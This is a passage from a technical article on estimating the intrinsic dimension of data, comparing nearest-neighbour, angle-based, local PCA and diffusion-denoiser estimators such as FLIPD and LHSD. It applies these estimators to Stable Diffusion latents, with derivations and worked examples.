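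Increasing the number of neighbours $k$ reduces the scatter in the estimate, but it also takes in regions where the law fails. In Levina and Bickel's simulations on Gaussian clouds, the estimate falls further below the true dimension as $k$ grows, and the shortfall is larger in higher dimensions and with fewer samples. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), a study of models trained on molecules and materials, however, reports almost the same MLE for every $k$ from 5 to 1,000, and close agreement with TwoNN. *Weight-Space Physics* (2026), on networks for simulating quantum fields, drops TwoNN because its estimates changed with subsample size. It instead uses the MLE with $k=10$ after reducing the data to five principal components, which left little room for an estimate above 5. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive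 and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, propose choosing the neighbourhood adaptively.

The estimates are sometimes too high. Facco and colleagues report that TwoNN overestimated the dimension of cubes and Gaussian clouds, contrary to the calculation above. Binnie and colleagues often found overestimates on data sampled from the set of rotations of a high-dimensional space. So no general factor can correct a published estimate. Calibrating on artificial data of known dimension has limits, because the bias depends on the shape of the distribution as well as the number of samples, as Levina and Bickel point out. Published benchmarks are also of limited help. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) uses a 5-dimensional sphere for most of its controlled tests, and Binnie and colleagues found that the settings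 that work best on one benchmark often fail on another.

### Using angles and local planes

Expected simplex skewness (ESS) estimates dimension from angles instead of distances. In its simplest version, it draws lines from the centre of a neighbourhood to two of the neighbours. The area of the triangle they span, divided by the area of a right triangle with legs of the same lengths, is $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the lines. For random directions, this sine averages 0.64 in a plane, 0.79 in three dimensions and 0.993 in 70 dimensions. The average approaches 1 because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. ESS averages the sines over all pairs of neighbours, giving longer lines more weight, and looks up which dimension would produce that average.

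This works at larger scales than counting neighbours does. A hundred neighbours provide 4,950 angles, and the angles in a round cloud stay the same however the density changes with distance from the centre. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, tested the three methods on 2,000 points from each of several artificial surfaces. With 100 neighbours, the average errors were:

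| Surface | True dimension | MLE | TwoNN | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 16 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| "Nonlinear" surface | 32 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| Sheet with peaks | 128 | 84.9 | 78.2 | 2.5 |
| Clifford torus | 32 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 30.9 |

The two distance methods gave estimates of about 43 and 50 for the 128-dimensional sheet, assuming their errors were underestimates, as one would expect. ESS does far better there but fails on the Clifford torus, which combines 32 circles and spans 64 straight axes, two for each circle. With so few samples, neighbours lie far apart around the circles, so the directions between them point along all 64 axes. The error of 31 is about what one would expect from a method that counted those axes. ESS also has a limit in high dimensions, and Yeats and colleagues found that its estimate for a 512-dimensional sphere was off by about 90.

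On a flat patch with unequal variances, the average squared cosine between two random directions is roughly one over the participation ratio, so ESS gives an estimate close to that ratio. Like the participation ratio, ESS therefore underweights directions with low variance.

Local PCA runs PCA in each neighbourhood and counts the large eigenvalues. Binnie and colleagues list several rules for deciding which eigenvalues are large, and warn that the estimated dimension can depend heavily on the chosen threshold. One rule keeps every eigenvalue above a fixed fraction of the largest, and another stops at the first big gap. A third compares the eigenvalues with those of a copy of the data with each feature's values shuffled across samples.

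Local PCA does best on flat data without noise, where the surplus eigenvalues are exactly zero. Kamkari and colleagues tested it on a mixture of three flat pieces of dimension 10, 80 and 200 in an 800-dimensional space, and its average error was 0.01. Each neighbourhood needed more than 200 points, since fewer cannot span 200 directions. On a 90-dimensional Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, local PCA's error was 21.9, compared with 1.7 for ESS. Both methods had errors of about 20 on a mixture of flat pieces of dimension 10, 30 and 90 in 100 dimensions, perhaps because the pieces pass so close to one another that a neighbourhood contains points from several.

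### Stable Diffusion's latents

In an early direct measurement on Stable Diffusion, Kvinge and colleagues applied the MLE and TwoNN to the 5,000 points they had recorded for each prompt and step. They used version 1-4 and set the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt affects the image, to 7.5. The four prompts were for a blue cat, a lake, a bulldog in the rain and an astronaut on horseback.

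For the final latents, the MLE gave dimensions of 55 to 70 depending on the prompt, and TwoNN gave 65 to 85. The two methods ranked the prompts in a similar order, but they agreed less well on the bottleneck. Kvinge and colleagues suggest this may be because the geometry there is more complicated, though they had no further evidence for it.

The MLE uses larger neighbourhoods than TwoNN, so its lower values are consistent with the usual bias in the distances, though Kvinge and colleagues do not say how many neighbours they used. A Gaussian cloud equally wide in every direction would need roughly 150 to 240 dimensions to give TwoNN readings of 65 to 85 from 5,000 samples. The latents are not such a cloud, so these figures cannot be used to correct the estimates, but they show that the error could be larger than the reading itself. Kvinge and colleagues also report that adding more images changed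 the estimates only slightly, but the estimate in the Gaussian example changes just as slowly while it is still far from the true dimension. Faint variation left over from the starting noise in thousands of thin directions would raise the readings, so 55 to 85 is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

These considerations also help explain how a set that in principle fills 16,384 dimensions can produce an estimate of 70. If a sample's nearest neighbor among 5,000 lies most of the way across the cloud, the methods measure the cloud at a scale close to its full width, where the thin directions have little effect on the estimate.

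The latents' estimated dimension falls steadily during denoising. A fall is credible, since the process starts from pure noise, but TwoNN greatly understates the early part of it. From 5,000 samples of the starting noise, whose true dimension is 16,384, TwoNN would give an estimate of only about 780.

The bottleneck's estimate instead follows a U-shape. Kvinge and colleagues traced its late rise to the time-step embedding with a small freezing test, which used 500 images of the blue cat and only the MLE. Only the embedding changed over the last ten steps, so the rise in that test must come from how the network processes the embedding. They conclude that the embedding is at least a significant contributor to the late rise.

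Their explanation, that the embedding adds an increasingly high-frequency signal, is incomplete. At any one step, all 500 samples receive the same embedding, and adding the same vector to every point leaves the distances between them unchanged. The distances change only because later layers rescale the shifted values and transform them nonlinearly. A bottleneck dimension therefore depends partly on where the samples lie when these operations are applied, so a difference between two steps can come from the network's settings rather than from what it represents.

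### Rare words and the bottleneck

Kvinge and colleagues also asked whether unusual prompts give higher dimensions. They completed the prompt "A cute ..." with ten words, including "raccoon", "slug", "opilio" (a snow crab), "solenodon" (a venomous mammal) and the invented "gabordorifond". For each prompt, they compared the MLE of dimension from 5,000 images with the prompt's perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability.

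Prompts with higher perplexity tended to have higher dimension in the bottleneck, but the latents showed almost no relation between the two. Kvinge and colleagues propose that rare prompts lie outside what the model learned, so its internal values become noisier. They also try to connect the result to scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the dimension of its data, but note that one reading of those laws predicts the opposite.

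The evidence for the correlation is thin. It consists of a scatter plot of ten points with no coefficient, and with that few points a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to pass the usual 5% test. The perplexity came from a separate language model rather than from Stable Diffusion's training captions, so it is an indirect measure of how rare a prompt was in training. Rare words may also differ from common ones in other ways. "Bat", for instance, could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and a mixture of the two would alter the distances whether or not the word is rare. The dimension also appears to have been measured at the last step, where the time-step embedding has the strongest effect. If the correlation is real, its absence in the latents suggests that the extra variation in the bottleneck either doesn't reach the image or is too small to show up against the other variation there.

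Kvinge later co-wrote the study by Yeats and colleagues, which includes a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. The study does not repeat the prompt comparison, and for that model it uses estimators based on the denoiser instead of the MLE and TwoNN. For images of a cat at low noise levels, the estimates amount to most of the latent's 16,384 dimensions. Because the model, method and scale all differ, this result neither confirms nor refutes the earlier estimates of 55 to 85.

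## Estimating dimension from the model's own denoiser

A trained denoiser can be used to estimate dimension even though close neighbours are scarce in high dimensions. It was trained on noisy versions of a very large number of images, so one can add noise to a single image and calculate the dimension from the network's output.

This method only works for the array that the model denoises, which is the VAE latent in Stable Diffusion and the pixels in some smaller models. Bottleneck activations have no denoiser, so measuring their dimension this way would require training a second diffusion model on them. The prompt can also change an image's dimension, because the score describes noisy versions of all the training images when the prompt is empty, but only of those that fit the caption when it is "a photo of a cat". The guided combination of these two scores that samplers use is generally not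 the score of any noised data, so the theory below does not cover it.

### What a denoiser can and cannot remove

Suppose the clean data lie along the first axis of a three-dimensional space, and a noisy point has the coordinates (0.3, 0.1, −0.2). Every clean point has zeros in the second and third coordinates, so the noise there must be 0.1 and −0.2. The noise in the first coordinate is ambiguous, because the clean point could be at 0.3 with no noise, at 0.2 with noise of 0.1, or at 0.4 with noise of −0.1. If the data are equally dense along this stretch of the line, positive and negative noise are equally likely, and the best guess for the noise in the first coordinate is zero.

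The same holds near a curved manifold, as long as the noise is small compared with the distance over which the manifold bends. A perfect denoiser removes the noise in the $D-d$ normal directions and leaves it in the $d$ tangent directions. For a latent of 16,384 numbers with an intrinsic dimension of 70, about 0.4% of the noise variance would remain.

### Counting normal directions

Near the manifold, the score points almost entirely in normal directions. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues used this in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) to build what they believe was the first dimension estimator based on a diffusion model. Kamkari and colleagues call it the normal bundle estimator, after the mathematical term for all of a manifold's normal directions taken together.

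The estimator takes one clean array and makes $K$ copies, each with fresh noise of a small standard deviation σ. The denoiser gives a score for each copy, and these scores become the columns of a matrix with $D$ rows. A singular value decomposition then finds $D$ perpendicular directions and, for each, a singular value $\gamma_i$ that measures how strongly the scores extend along it. The values are large for normal directions and small for tangent ones. Sorting them from largest to smallest and finding the biggest drop gives the number of normal directions, and subtracting this from $D$ gives the estimate:

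$$\hat d=D-\underset{1\le i\le D-1}{\arg\max}\,(\gamma_i-\gamma_{i+1}).$$

For data on a line in three dimensions, with a spread of 1 along it and σ = 0.1, the scores near the centre typically have size 10 along each normal axis and 0.1 along the line. The singular values drop most after the second, so the estimate is 3 − 2 = 1. The rule can only return values from 1 to $D-1$, so it cannot give the correct dimension of 0 for an isolated point.

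The published version of *Diffusion Models Encode the Intrinsic Dimension of Data Manifolds* (Stanczuk, Batzolis and colleagues, 2024) proves that, as the noise approaches zero, the score at any point close enough to a smooth, compact manifold points directly toward the nearest point on the manifold. At the noise levels used in practice, the network only approximates the score, uneven data density adds a component tangent to the manifold, and curvature makes the normal directions differ between noisy copies of the same image.

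The noise may have to be smaller than their argument implies. They state that over 99% of the noisy copies fall within 3σ of the clean point, but that is true only in one dimension. The typical distance in $D$ dimensions is $\sigma\sqrt D$, which is 10σ in 100 dimensions and 128σ in the latent space of Stable Diffusion. The manifold must be approximately flat over that distance.

The method can correctly estimate the dimension of a strongly bent curve. Stanczuk and colleagues tested it on the curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t), which varies along all 100 axes. A PCA-based method estimated 98 dimensions, while their method estimated 1, the correct value. For spheres of dimension 10 and 50, it estimated 11 and 51. A 10-dimensional sphere spans 11 axes, so the method may have failed to count the direction pointing to the centre as normal to the sphere.

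Because estimates vary between starting points, Stanczuk and colleagues recommend taking the largest. This makes sense for a single manifold, but on a union of manifolds it would return only the dimension of the highest-dimensional piece. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) proposes estimating the dimension at every sample and plotting a histogram, whose peaks give the number of pieces and their dimensions. Its analysis assumes that the learned score is accurate enough, because the network size needed for the best accuracy depends on the dimensions being estimated.

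The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The scores must cover every normal direction, so $K$ has to be at least $D-d$, and Stanczuk and colleagues use $K=4D$. For Stable Diffusion, this means running the denoiser 65,536 times per image and building a matrix with more than a billion entries.

### From falling density to FLIPD

A different approach looks at how quickly noise thins out the data. Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues (2022), in *LIDL*, illustrate it with a square, an interval and a single point, all in a plane. Doubling the noise leaves the density at the middle of the square unchanged, because as much probability flows in as flows out. It halves the density at the middle of the interval, which loses probability in one normal direction, and quarters it at the isolated point, which loses probability in two. In general, for small noise,

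$$\log p_\sigma(x)=(d-D)\log\sigma+\text{a bounded term}.$$

The LIDL method adds several amounts of noise to the data set and trains a separate density model on each noisy version. To estimate the dimension at $x$, it plots the log-density there against log σ, fits a straight line, and adds $D$ to the slope. Tempczyk and colleagues used normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that can compute the density of any input. An advantage of LIDL is that the noise level sets the scale explicitly, but the method needs a new model for every level.

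A diffusion model already covers all the noise levels. Kamkari and colleagues first showed how to get LIDL's densities from a single diffusion model, and then how to compute the slope directly, without any densities or line fitting. They call the result FLIPD, from LID and the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a density changes as noise accumulates. Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, give a short derivation. When the clean array is not shrunk, added noise spreads probability as heat spreads through a solid:

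$$\frac{\partial p_\sigma}{\partial\sigma}=\sigma\,\Delta p_\sigma,$$

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives along all $D$ axes. Dividing by $p_\sigma$ and multiplying by σ turns the left side into the slope of the log-density against log σ. On the right, $\Delta p_\sigma/p_\sigma$ equals $\operatorname{tr}\nabla s+\|s\|^2$, where $s$ is the score. The matrix $\nabla s$ is the score's Jacobian, which holds the rate of change of each number in the score as each number in the input changes, and tr is the sum of its diagonal. Since the slope is close to $d-D$, adding $D$ gives

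$$\mathrm{FLIPD}(x,\sigma)=D+\sigma^2\left(\operatorname{tr}\nabla s(x,\sigma)+\|s(x,\sigma)\|^2\right).$$

If the model shrinks the clean array as it adds noise, one has to shrink $x$ by the same factor before computing the score $s$. For a network that predicts noise, $s$ is the prediction divided by $-\sigma$.

The formula is easy to check by hand for data that follow a standard Gaussian along a line in three dimensions. After adding noise, the variance is $1+\sigma^2$ along the line and $\sigma^2$ along the other two axes, so the score is

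$$s(x,\sigma)=\left(-\frac{x_1}{1+\sigma^2},\;-\frac{x_2}{\sigma^2},\;-\frac{x_3}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

At the origin the score is zero, and only the trace remains:

$$\mathrm{FLIPD}=3+\sigma^2\left(-\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}-\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\right)=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The estimate is 0.99 at σ = 0.1 and 0.5 at σ = 1. It falls as σ grows because the noise is no longer small compared with the length of the line, and the line starts to look like a point. The two normal directions cancel exactly at any noise level.

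Away from the origin, the squared norm adds $\sigma^2x_1^2/(1+\sigma^2)^2$ to the estimate. At σ = 1, the estimate is 2.75 for the clean point at $x_1 = 3$ and 4.5 for the one at $x_1 = 4$, which is more than the number of axes. So FLIPD can be far too high for an unusual image if the noise level is too large, even when the score is exact.

### What the theory guarantees

LIDL's formula includes a bounded term that can still vary with the noise level, and any slope it has enters the estimate. Kamkari and colleagues proved that this slope vanishes as the noise goes to zero if the manifold is flat. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) extends the proof to curved manifolds and to unions of manifolds with different dimensions, as long as the manifolds are a positive distance apart. The density must also be continuous and positive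 at the point where dimension is estimated, and the data must not spread too widely. The paper also proves a matching result for noise drawn uniformly from a ball. In that case, the slope measures how fast the probability inside a ball around $x$ grows with its radius, the same growth law that nearest-neighbour methods use.

Seo and colleagues make the link to neighbours more direct. With the exact score, FLIPD equals

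$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|x_0-x\|^2\,w(x_0)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[w(x_0)\right]},\qquad w(x_0)=e^{-\|x_0-x\|^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where the averages run over clean data $x_0$. This is a weighted mean of the squared distances from $x$, in which nearby data count most. On a flat, evenly filled patch the weighted mean is $d\sigma^2$, so the ratio is $d$. It can never be negative, so a negative estimate from a real model shows that the learned score is wrong.

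Seo and colleagues prove that, on a smooth manifold with a smooth density, the value at noise level σ differs from $d$ by at most a constant times σ². The error on the Gaussian line follows the same pattern and is about 0.01 at σ = 0.1. Reducing the noise shrinks this error, but the number of training samples limits how small σ can be. On the least favourable data in their class, the best possible estimator from $n$ samples has a mean squared error of order $1/(n\sigma^d)$. The product $n\sigma^d$ is proportional to the number of samples within a distance σ. Halving σ at the same mean squared error therefore takes $2^d$ times as many samples, just as halving the distance to the nearest neighbour does.

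This limit applies to any estimate computed from the samples alone, including one from a score network. A denoiser can still do better on images if they are more regular than the worst case and the network's design suits that regularity. Stanczuk and colleagues credit the assumptions built into the network for their method's advantage over nearest-neighbour methods. A network that fitted its training set exactly would give an estimate near 0 at each training image once σ was much smaller than the distance to the nearest other training image, because the other images would have almost no weight in the denoiser's output.

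### The cost of FLIPD

Computing the trace exactly takes one derivative calculation for each of the $D$ numbers in the array. Hutchinson's method avoids most of this work. It draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes $v^\top(\nabla s)v$, whose average over many draws is the trace. Each draw needs only the product of the Jacobian and one vector, which automatic differentiation can calculate without building the matrix. Kamkari and colleagues measured these running times per image:

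| Images | Numbers in the array | FLIPD | Normal bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.10 s | 1.6 s |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.13 s | 10.8 s |
| LAION, in Stable Diffusion's latent | 16,384 | 0.20 s | more than 9,000 s |

The last figure covers only the 2.5 hours needed to build the matrix of scores, without the singular value decomposition. The FLIPD times are not directly comparable with one another, because Kamkari and colleagues used 50 random vectors for the small images and just one for Stable Diffusion. Fifty would take up to 10 seconds there, which is still about 900 times faster than the normal bundle. (They take the dimension of a latent to be that of the picture, since the encoder and decoder nearly undo each other, but leave this untested.)

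When the trace is estimated from one random vector, the error depends on how that vector is drawn. For a perfect denoiser and a flat manifold of dimension 70, a vector of Gaussian numbers gives the trace term a standard deviation of about 180, more than twice the dimension. If each entry is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the standard deviation is at most 12, because the vector's squared length is always exactly $D$ and only the 70 tangent directions contribute randomness. Yeats and colleagues used eight ±1 vectors for their FLIPD estimates.

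### The training loss as an estimate

Yeats and colleagues use the quantity that a diffusion model's training minimises in the first place. For a clean array $x$ it is

$$L(x,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left\|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon(x+\sigma\varepsilon,\sigma)\right\|^2,$$

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the network's prediction of it. To compute the estimate, one adds noise to $x$, runs the network once, sums the squared errors over all $D$ numbers, and averages over a few draws of noise.

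A perfect model makes no error in the normal directions. In each of the $d$ tangent directions its best guess is zero, so the squared error is the noise variance, 1, and the total is $d$. The lowest loss any network can reach at a small noise level is therefore the average dimension of its training data. Many training programs report the mean over the array instead of the sum, and multiplying that mean by $D$ recovers the sum. A dimension of 70 in Stable Diffusion's latent space would appear as a mean loss of 0.0043.

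The result assumes an infinitely thin manifold. Yeats and colleagues also consider data with a Gaussian thickness of $\hat\sigma$ in every normal direction, and show that the average loss is then at least

$$d+(D-d)\,\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\hat\sigma^2}.$$

If the manifold's thickness equals the noise level, each normal direction adds 1/2 to the loss, so a 70-dimensional manifold in Stable Diffusion's latent space would give a loss of more than 8,000. The bound also requires the manifold to be nearly flat and the density nearly constant over a distance of σ. On the Gaussian line, the average loss is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, which drops below the true dimension of 1 as the noise grows.

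Network error can only raise the average loss above its minimum, so it biases the estimates upward. The random draws of noise add a modest error. For a dimension of 70, the standard deviation is about 12 with one draw and 4 with the eight that Yeats and colleagues used. The method needs no derivatives, and in their tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 it used about 60% as much memory as FLIPD.

Although the denoising loss involves no derivatives, it contains the trace of the Jacobian. Expanding the square and integrating by parts gives

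$$L(x,\sigma)=D+\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[2\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}\nabla s+\sigma^2\|s\|^2\right],$$

with the score taken at the noisy copy $x+\sigma\varepsilon$. Multiplying the noise by the network's output and averaging reveals how the output changes with the input, much as Hutchinson's random vectors do. FLIPD has the same two terms, with the trace counted once instead of twice, and takes them at $x$ itself.

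That last difference may favour the denoising loss. In training, the network's inputs at noise level σ lie about $\sigma\sqrt D$ from a clean image. FLIPD gives the network a clean image labelled as having noise level σ, which almost never occurs in training.

### Filtering the spectrum

*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) also uses the Jacobian, but counts its tangent directions instead of summing its diagonal. The matrix $H=-\nabla s$ measures how sharply the log-density curves downwards in each direction. When the noise is small, $d$ of its eigenvalues are close to zero, corresponding to the tangent directions, and the other $D-d$ are close to $1/\sigma^2$, corresponding to the normal directions. The Local Hessian Spectral Dimension (LHSD) is the number of eigenvalues near zero.

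A hard threshold would be difficult to apply without computing every eigenvalue. Osada instead passes each eigenvalue λ through a smooth filter and sums the results:

$$\mathrm{LHSD}(x,\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}f(\lambda_i),\qquad f(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+\left(|\lambda|\sigma^2/c\right)^p}.$$

Osada uses $c=0.1$ and $p=4$ in most experiments. With these values, the filter is close to 1 for eigenvalues well below $0.1/\sigma^2$ and close to 0 for those well above it.

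Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates this sum without finding the eigenvalues. It draws a random vector of +1s and −1s and multiplies it by $H$ a few times, making each result perpendicular to the earlier ones. After $m$ multiplications it has an $m\times m$ matrix that summarises how $H$ acts on that vector. The eigenvalues of this small matrix, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$, stand in for the full spectrum. Each has a weight $\tau_j^2$, the squared first entry of its eigenvector, and the weights add up to 1. The estimate from one random vector is

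$$D\sum_{j=1}^{m}\tau_j^2f(\theta_j),$$

and the final estimate is the average over several vectors.

A small $m$ is enough when the spectrum has two tight groups. A random vector has about $d/D$ of its squared length in the tangent directions. If $m=2$, the small matrix ideally has one eigenvalue near zero, with a weight of about $d/D$, and one near $1/\sigma^2$, with the remaining weight. The filter keeps only the first weight, and multiplying it by $D$ gives an estimate of $d$. With eight random vectors, the standard deviation of this estimate is again about 4 for a dimension of 70.

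Osada uses eight vectors and multiplies each by $H$ two or five times, which takes 16 to 40 products. FLIPD with an exact trace needs 3,072 products for a CIFAR-10 image. On test data with 784 numbers per point, LHSD took about 0.5 seconds with two multiplications per vector and 1.2 seconds with five, while exact FLIPD took 120 seconds. FLIPD with eight random vectors took 1.3 seconds on the same data, though its average error rose above 12. Osada's conclusion that LHSD is the only method whose computation grows linearly with $D$ holds only in comparison with exact FLIPD.

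LHSD needs a clear gap between the two groups of eigenvalues. The Lanczos procedure also assumes that $H$ is symmetric, which is true for an exact score but only approximately true for a network's output.

### Counting and summing the same spectrum

All four estimators can be written in terms of the numbers $u_i=\sigma^2\lambda_i$, which are near 0 for tangent directions and near 1 for normal ones:

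| Estimator | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Normal bundle | $D$ minus the number of $u_i$ before the largest drop |
| FLIPD | $\sum(1-u_i)+\sigma^2\|s\|^2$ |
| Denoising loss | $\sum(1-u_i)^2+\sigma^2\|s\|^2$ |
| LHSD | $\sum 1/\left(1+(\lvert u_i\rvert/c)^p\right)$ |

The expressions for FLIPD and LHSD are exact. The other two expressions hold when the score changes almost linearly over the region that the noisy copies cover, and the one for the normal bundle also requires the score to be near zero at $x$.

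The estimators agree when every $u_i$ is exactly 0 or 1, and differ in how they treat values in between. If the data have a Gaussian spread of $r$ in some direction, then $u=\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+r^2)$, and at the centre of the data that direction adds the following amounts:

| Spread of the data | FLIPD | Denoising loss | LHSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3σ | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| σ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
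| 3σ | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 10σ | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The second and fourth rows are the Gaussian line at σ = 1 and σ = 0.1. FLIPD counts each direction narrower than the noise as a fraction of a dimension, while LHSD effectively counts only directions wider than about 3σ.

Estimators that count each narrow direction as a fraction of a dimension can give large totals when there are thousands of such directions. An example is a Gaussian cloud with 70 directions of spread 1 and 16,300 of spread 0.05, measured at σ = 0.1. At its centre, FLIPD gives about 3,330, the denoising loss 720 and LHSD 74. At a typical point, the squared norm of the score raises the FLIPD estimate to about 5,940 and the denoising-loss estimate to about 3,330, while LHSD still gives 74. The normal bundle would give 70, but would need more than 65,000 runs of the denoiser. The two counting methods, LHSD and the normal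 bundle, are clearly better here for finding how many directions are wider than the noise. If the widths instead declined gradually from 1 to 0.05, the spectrum would have no gap, and the count would depend on the cutoff.

Osada's main objection to summing is that small errors in the score also add up. Suppose the true dimension is 70 and a network's $u_i$ is 0.99 instead of 1 in each of 16,314 normal directions. FLIPD then rises by 163. If the $u_i$ were 1.01, it would fall by 163 to a negative number, and Osada did find negative FLIPD estimates in practice. The filter in LHSD is nearly flat around 1, so the same errors hardly change LHSD's estimate.

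The objection is much weaker against the denoising loss, which squares the errors. In the same example, the loss rises by only 1.6 in either case. Osada's experiments do not include this loss, so they do not show which of the two is more accurate.

Yeats and colleagues argue the opposite, that summing needs far fewer samples than counting. They collected the errors $\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon$ from several noisy copies into a matrix. Counting its large eigenvalues requires at least $d$ copies. Their sum is the denoising loss, which was already accurate with 8 copies on a manifold of dimension 128. This is a good argument against counting from a matrix of samples, as the normal bundle method does. It doesn't apply to LHSD, which estimates the count from a few random vectors.

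FLIPD and LHSD both depend on the derivative of the score, but training only compares the score's values with the noise. A network can fit those values closely and still have the wrong derivative. Seo and colleagues note that extending their guarantee to a trained network would require bounds on the errors in both the score and the trace of its derivative on the manifold, and the training loss provides neither. Osada also considers it unclear whether a low training loss and realistic samples ensure an accurate spectrum.

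## Choosing the noise level and checking the estimate

Even with an exact score, we would still have to choose a noise level, because an estimator can give different correct answers at different levels. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with the surface of a doughnut, a tube of radius 1 that closes into a ring of radius 10. Up close, a point on the surface can move in two directions, around the tube or along the ring. From far away, the tube looks like a line, and only movement along the ring is visible.

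With an exact score, a circle of radius $r$ adds

$$2\kappa\left(1-\frac{I_1(\kappa)}{I_0(\kappa)}\right),\qquad \kappa=\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2},$$

to the FLIPD estimate, where $I_0$ and $I_1$ are modified Bessel functions. A point on the doughnut gets approximately one such amount from the tube and one from the ring:

| Noise level σ | Around the tube | Along the ring | FLIPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
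| 1 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.2 |

At the highest noise level, even the ring has shrunk to a point. Kamkari and colleagues found the same pattern with a model trained on a doughnut with a circle inside its tube. At low noise, FLIPD gave a dimension of 2 for the doughnut and 1 for the circle, and at high noise it gave 1 for both.

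They also tried a Gaussian cloud on ten axes, with a variance of 0.0001 along three of them, 1 along another three and 1,000 along the last four. The FLIPD curve levelled off at 7, and then at 4 at a noise level of about 6.2. The exact formula also gives a third value, 10, at σ = 0.001, because the standard deviation along even the three narrowest axes is then ten times the noise level.

### Gaps in the spectrum

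*Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in the eigenvalues of the score's Jacobian. When the data vary by different amounts in different subspaces, the sorted eigenvalues have several gaps instead of one. In the ten-axis example, the rescaled eigenvalues $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ at σ = 5.6 are 0.03 for the four widest directions and at least 0.97 for the other six, so the largest gap gives a dimension of 4. At σ = 0.1, they are at most 0.01 for the seven widest directions and 0.99 for the other three, which gives a dimension of 7. For two groups of directions with spreads $a$ and $b$, the gap between them is widest at $\sigma=\sqrt{ab}$.

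Ventura and colleagues divide image generation into three phases on this basis. At first, the noise hides the manifold completely and the sample moves at random. Then intermediate gaps appear as the process fits the distribution of the data along the manifold. Finally, these gaps close and one gap sharpens at the manifold's full dimension. Their exact analysis covers data on a flat manifold.

Someone who wants only the main ways images vary should look at an intermediate gap, and someone who wants all of them should use the lowest noise at which the score is still reliable. But there may not be any gaps. Suppose the spread in the $i$-th direction is $1/i$. The number of directions wider than σ is then about $1/\sigma$, or about 10 at σ = 0.1 and 100 at σ = 0.01. Halving the noise roughly doubles the count at every scale. Such data have no single dimension, and any number reported as the dimension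 depends on the choice of σ as much as on the data.

### How thin directions add up

For latents, the most serious effect of scale comes from thin directions, because there are so many of them. Yeats and colleagues derived a lower bound on the denoising loss of $d+(D-d)\,\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$, where τ is the manifold's thickness. For a latent with $D$ = 16,384, $d$ = 100 and τ = 0.01, the bound is about 261 at σ = 0.1, 726 at σ = 0.05 and 8,242 at σ = 0.01. Reducing the excess over $d$ to about 10 requires σ = 0.4, or 40 times the thickness.

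The bound assumes that the manifold extends far beyond the noise in its own 100 directions. If the spread in those directions is 1, they start to disappear before the thin ones have stopped counting:

| Noise level σ | Lower bound | Denoising loss, spread of 1 | LHSD, spread of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,242 | 8,242 | 126 |
| 0.05 | 726 | 726 | 102 |
| 0.1 | 261 | 260 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 141 | 137 | 99 |
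| 0.4 | 110 | 96 | 23 |
| 1 | 102 | 52 | 2 |

The denoising loss passes through 100 between σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4 without levelling off, so a reader could not identify the correct value from that column alone. LHSD stays near 100 from σ = 0.05 to σ = 0.2, because these data have a clean gap between spreads of 0.01 and 1.

Yeats and colleagues found the same overall pattern in Stable Diffusion 3.5. They generated 500 images of 256 × 256 pixels from the prompt "a photo of a cat" and estimated dimensions with the empty prompt, so the results describe each picture's place among all images, not only among cats. Each image's latent has 16,384 numbers, as in Stable Diffusion 1. At low noise, both FLIPD and the denoising loss gave estimates of most of the 16,384 dimensions. At high noise, the estimates were almost zero, as if the images were a single point. FLIPD's estimates were higher on average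 at every noise level, but the two methods' estimates were highly correlated across images.

Neither end of that range is very informative about images. At high noise, the input is nearly all noise, so the network can predict the noise almost perfectly whatever the data are. At low noise, the high estimates may reflect real variation in thousands of thin directions, as expected if the sampler cannot remove dimensions. But a network that had learned nothing and always predicted zero noise would have a denoising loss of exactly 16,384. Distinguishing real variation from a failure to learn requires testing the network on data of known thickness.

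On Stable Diffusion 2, which uses a U-Net, FLIPD estimates became negative at higher noise levels. Yeats and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion 3.5 avoids this because of how its output is converted into a noise prediction.

### Knees

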